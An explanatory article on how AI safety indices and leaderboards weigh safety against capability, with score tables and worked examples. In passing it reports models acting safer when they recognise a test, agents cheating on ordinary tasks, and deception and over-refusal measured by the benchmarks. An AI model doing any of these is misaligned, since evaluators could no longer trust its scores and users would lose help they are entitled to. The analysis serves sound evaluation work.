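An index maker that wants safety to count can combine it with capability in one score, report it as a separate score, or require a minimum safety score for a model to be ranked. If model X scores 80 on capability and 40 on safety, while model Y scores 65 on both, which one ranks higher depends on the design.

| Design | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
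| Mean with equal weights | 60 | 65 | Y |
| Mean with 75% on capability and 25% on safety | 70 | 65 | X |
| Geometric mean | 57 | 65 | Y |
| Minimum safety score of 50, then capability | Excluded | 65 | Y |
| Chart with two axes | 80 and 40 | 65 and 65 | Neither |

Each design contains a value judgement. With equal weights, a point of safety counts as much as a point of capability. With 75% of the weight on capability and 25% on safety, it counts a third as much. The two models tie when capability has 62.5% of the weight. An index maker who gives capability more weight than that is treating X's 15-point lead on capability as more important than Y's 25-point lead on safety.

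The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. It penalises imbalance, so a model with a safety score of zero would get zero overall, however capable it was. X's capability score is twice its safety score, so raising its safety by one point helps about as much as raising its capability by two. For Y, a one-point rise in either score helps equally. The index maker still has to choose weights, and giving capability 75% and safety 25% would put X back in front, by 67 to 65.

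With a minimum safety score, no amount of capability can make up for poor safety, but Y gains nothing by scoring 65 instead of 51. The result also depends on how hard the safety test is. If tougher attacks took 20 points off both safety scores, Y would still win under equal weights, but the minimum would exclude both models. Luck matters most near the cut-off. A model that would refuse 51% of all harmful requests has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring below 50% on a test of 200 requests.

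The two-axis chart lets readers decide how to weigh capability against safety, and a children's charity may well choose differently from a physics laboratory. Readers can still rule out some models, since one that scored 60 on both axes would be worse than Y however the two scores were weighted. But X's developer can advertise the capability score and leave out the safety score.

The designs also give developers different incentives. Under the geometric mean, one more point of safety raises X's combined score by 0.70 points, while one more point of capability raises it by 0.35. Under the minimum, the developer has a strong reason to raise X's safety score by ten points, but no reason to raise it further.

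A safety score alone can understate the danger of a capable model. If the safety scores are the percentages of harmful requests refused, X helps with 60% of them and Y with 35%. X's help is also likely to be more useful to a criminal, because X is more capable.

### The AI Dashboard

The AI Dashboard's separate rankings also leave the trade-off to the reader. At launch, the Center for AI Safety described a text index covering coding, systems administration, expert and abstract reasoning, and text adventure games. The vision index covers embodied reasoning, navigation, mental visualisation, intuitive physics and puzzles. The Risk Index, on which lower is safer, averages these six tests:

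- **Agent Red Teaming:** whether attackers can get an AI agent to break its rules, for example by revealing confidential information.
- **Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set:** whether a model answers expert-level virology questions that experts think it should refuse.
- **Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration:** how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy.
- **MASK:** whether pressure can make a model say something it doesn't believe.
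- **Machiavelli:** how much a model deceives others in text-based games.
- **TextQuests Harm:** how often a model takes wantonly harmful actions in adventure games.

Two models in the launch results were much like X and Y. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on both capability rankings and ninth on risk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came second on both capability rankings and was the safest model, with a Risk Index score of 33.6.

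The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies partly on evidence from the dashboard, has more recent results. The six tests were the same on 15 May 2026.

| Model | Agent Red Teaming | Virology | Miscalibration | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 42.3 |
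| Grok 4.3 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | – | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | 69.3 |

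The six tests have equal nominal weights but unequal effective weights. Virology scores have a range of 58 points and Machiavelli scores only 14, so refusing virology questions separates the models far more than their results on Machiavelli do. Without the virology test, Grok 4.3 would fall from third place to fifth, behind Qwen3.6 Max Preview and GLM 5.1.

Qwen has no result for Agent Red Teaming, so its average covers only the other five tests. If it had scored 68 on that test, the best result outside Anthropic and OpenAI, its average would have been 58.3 and it would have ranked behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averaging only the available tests can therefore reward a model for missing a test on which it would have done badly.

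### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis chose the two-axis design. Its launch article for the Safety Index has one chart of safety scores against Intelligence Index scores and another of refusal rates against the same scores. The Safety Index combines four public tests, including FORTRESS from the data company Scale AI, with a new test that checks whether models still refuse when prompts use common tricks to get around refusals.

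Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and political preference because the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. This makes the score easier to defend, but it covers less than its name suggests, and a model could rank first while still flattering its users or mishandling their medical records.

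For proprietary models, Artificial Analysis sends requests through the developer's service, which may include filters outside the model. It runs open-weights models on its own machines without such filters, because a determined attacker could do the same. Testing without filters is a reasonable way to judge misuse, but it is less informative for a bank that runs an open-weights model behind its own filters, which might make the model much safer than it was in the test.

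The index also has commercial ties. Artificial Analysis launched it alongside a list of business risks developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which make models, and Scale AI is another supporter. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), published the same day, describes how the company trained Nvidia's Nemotron models to be safer in four risk areas from an Nvidia and Microsoft taxonomy. So Scale both supplies one of the index's tests and trains models to handle the kinds of request it contains. This training may well make the models safer, but a high FORTRESS score for Nemotron would be weaker evidence of general safety than the same score for a model whose developer had no such help.

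### Grading companies instead of models

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The existential safety domain covers how companies prepare for extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

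Staff at the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. They graded against fixed standards, not on a curve. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

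| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Benchmarks are a small part of these scores. Four of the nine indicators in the current harms domain are sets of safety benchmarks, including the Center for AI Safety's. If the experts weighted those nine equally, benchmark results would make up about 7% of a company's overall score.

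Company grades can therefore differ sharply from model scores. xAI's Grok 4.3 had the third-best average on the Risk Index, but xAI failed the current harms domain. The experts cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including minors. Testing whether a model refuses questions is different from assessing whether its developer prevents abuse of the finished product, so readers might want both results.

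The index's main weakness is that it depends on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and often can't tell poor safety from poor transparency. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. The experts' individual grades are also confidential, so outsiders can't check how much one harsh or generous grader changed the result. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

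The institute used Arena's capability ranking of 11 April to help decide which companies to include in this index, so a developer with a dangerous but low-ranked model might receive no grade.

### What developers publish at release

Reporting safety beside capability requires safety results for most models, but developers publish far fewer of these than capability results. AI-Radar's *The Global AI Landscape* summarises a table from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Almost every leading developer reported capability benchmarks, but most of the table's entries for safety and responsible AI benchmarks were empty. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of these. For most models, developers reported nothing on fairness, security or human agency.

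When an entry is empty, the developer may still have tested the model but used its own tests or kept the results private. Either way, readers don't have the results they need to compare models. Disclosure is also declining. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40.

Laws in California, New York and Illinois, which are in force or due to take effect, require large developers to publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model. The report must include a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Companies that sign it promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission if doing so would undermine the tests.

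These terms are useful for showing who did the testing, but a summary of outside involvement doesn't include a score that readers could plot against capability. There is also a gap in timing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, while Meta said that tests of Muse Spark finished before such use.

Developers also influence what outsiders can publish. OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about a model after its release, but they need the company's approval to publish results from pre-release testing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have the final say over which findings go into their own model reports. A shared standard could require developers to publish every result from an agreed set of tests.

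The standard would also have to prevent developers from reporting capability with a model's filters off and safety with them on, because no customer can buy that combination. It would need a rule for missing results too. Counting a missing safety test as a failure would give developers a reason to run it, while leaving it out of the average would give them a reason to skip tests on which they expected to do badly.

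The institute's report shows how much a rule for leaving out scores can matter. On HELM Safety, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.00 on BBQ, the test of social discrimination, but has an average of 0.87. That average matches the other four tests alone, and including the zero would lower it to 0.70. BBQ has three options per question, so random guessing should score about a third, and the zero probably reflects a technical fault. Leaving it out is sensible, but the rule for doing so should be public.

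### Safetywashing

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues calculated an overall capability score for each of many models from its results on capability benchmarks. They found that results on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with this score and with the amount of computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, the practice the paper's title refers to.

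A chart that plots safety against capability would be misleading if the safety scores largely measure capability. The models would lie near a rising line, and the most capable ones would appear to be the safest.

The Center for AI Safety responds by choosing tests whose scores don't automatically improve as models grow. At launch, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on capability and ninth on risk, which suggests that the Risk Index isn't just another capability ranking. But greater capability may still improve scores on one of its tests. If a model always states 90% confidence in its answers and its accuracy rises from 20% to 70%, the gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 70 points to 20, even though its stated confidence hasn't changed. That alone would lower its Risk Index score by about eight points, more than the difference between GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

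Another remedy is to report how a model's safety score compares with those of equally capable models. Suppose models that score 80 on capability usually score 68 on safety, and those that score 65 usually score 59. X, with a safety score of 40, is then 28 points below expectation, and Y is six above. This comparison is a fairer guide to how much work each developer has put into safety but a worse guide to danger, because a model can beat expectations and still help with a third of harmful requests.

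A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability. A more capable agent may delete fewer files by accident, which benefits its users whatever the reason. But that improvement isn't evidence that the developer tried harder on safety, or that the model would also resist a deliberate attack. Stanford's AI Index reports that models with good safety ratings in normal use did worse under attack.

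### Refusing everything

Newer tests pair harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. In Scale AI's example, an analyst might ask for a summary of public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant, or ask how to cause one. A good model should answer the first and refuse the second.

Index makers differ in whether they combine the two results. Scale Labs reports resistance to misuse and excessive refusal separately in FORTRESS. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals. If refusals had two thirds of the weight, a model that refused everything would score 67, the same as a model that answered every harmless request but refused only half of the harmful ones. The average prevents a model from getting the top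 score by refusing everything, but it can still hide that behavior, so readers need to see both rates.

Results for GLM 5.1 show why it is useful to test models on both harmful and harmless requests. It had the best score of eight models, 0.94, on AIR-Bench, which checks whether models refuse 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies. It had the worst score, 0.46, on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Excessive refusal is a likely but incomplete explanation, because GLM 5.1 also had the lowest score, 0.81, on the obviously harmful requests in SimpleSafetyTests.

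Which model ranks as safest also depends on the tests used. In the institute's report, Claude Opus 4.7 led on the Risk Index and on TrustLLM, which includes tests of privacy and ethics. Qwen3.6 Max Preview led on HELM Safety, and GLM 5.1 led on AIR-Bench. Mistral Large 3 came last on all four. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) argues that safety is hard to standardise because it means different things in different settings, such as protecting patients' privacy in a hospital and giving age-appropriate answers in a school. Mistral's results suggest that a shared standard may still identify weak models even if it can't settle which model is safest.

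### Behaving well only during tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with ordinary users. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest on the Risk Index at launch, but Anthropic's own safety audit had found that it tended to notice when it was being evaluated.

Recognising even some of the tests could change a model's rank. Suppose a model behaves safely 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 80% of the time otherwise. If it recognises half the tests, it will score 89.5%. A rival that never recognises tests and behaves safely 85% of the time will rank lower, although it is safer in use. If more capable models are better at spotting tests, the error will also favour the models at the top of the capability ranking.

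Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or keep some of them secret and choose them at random. They can also publish how often a model appeared to recognise a test and compare its behaviour when it did and didn't, although a model may recognise a test without showing it. Even with these measures, a good score doesn't prove that a model is safe. *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model*, which describes an early version of the safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, says that a good result means only that the tests found no critical weakness. A bad result is more informative, since a model is unlikely to behave worse because it recognises a test.

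### One serious failure

An average can also hide one very bad result. Grok 4.3's Risk Index average of 47.1 includes a score of 90.1 on Agent Red Teaming, close to the worst in the table. A company planning to let an AI agent read its email would care much more about that score than about the model's excellent 3.9 on adventure games.

Models could instead be ranked by their worst result, but Grok would still be third. Claude Opus 4.7's worst score is 56.0, GPT-5.5's is 84.0 and Grok's is 90.1, while every other model's is at least 90.9. The average hides a serious weakness in Grok, but most of its rivals have one too. The same is true of the companies' grades. Anthropic has the highest overall grade, 2.66, but if each company were graded on its weakest domain, none would get more than a D+.

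A published minimum for each hazard would make such failures visible. The research organisation FAR.AI took this approach in July 2026, when *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranked safeguards and set a minimum standard for them. The case for a minimum is stronger for resistance to misuse than for most other qualities, because an attacker can choose which model to use. If nine models refuse to help with a weapon and the tenth agrees, the average refusal rate is 90%, but the attacker can still get help from the tenth.

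Another option is to publish results for each hazard separately, with no overall score. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this with 17 benchmarks whose questions are private, and has reports on 78 models. The table shows three results for models released in November 2026. The first two columns show the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's safeguards, and the third shows how often an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task.

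| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, so readers can rank them on these three hazards without weights. Weights are necessary only when the order differs between columns, and those differences are themselves useful to a buyer. A full comparison isn't possible yet because Gray Swan has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but only eight for Gemini 4 Neon.

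Small percentages can also be misleading, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 44% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards at least once, and a 13% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from each failure and a developer may ban the account. A minimum standard would therefore have to specify the number of attempts as well as the acceptable failure rate.
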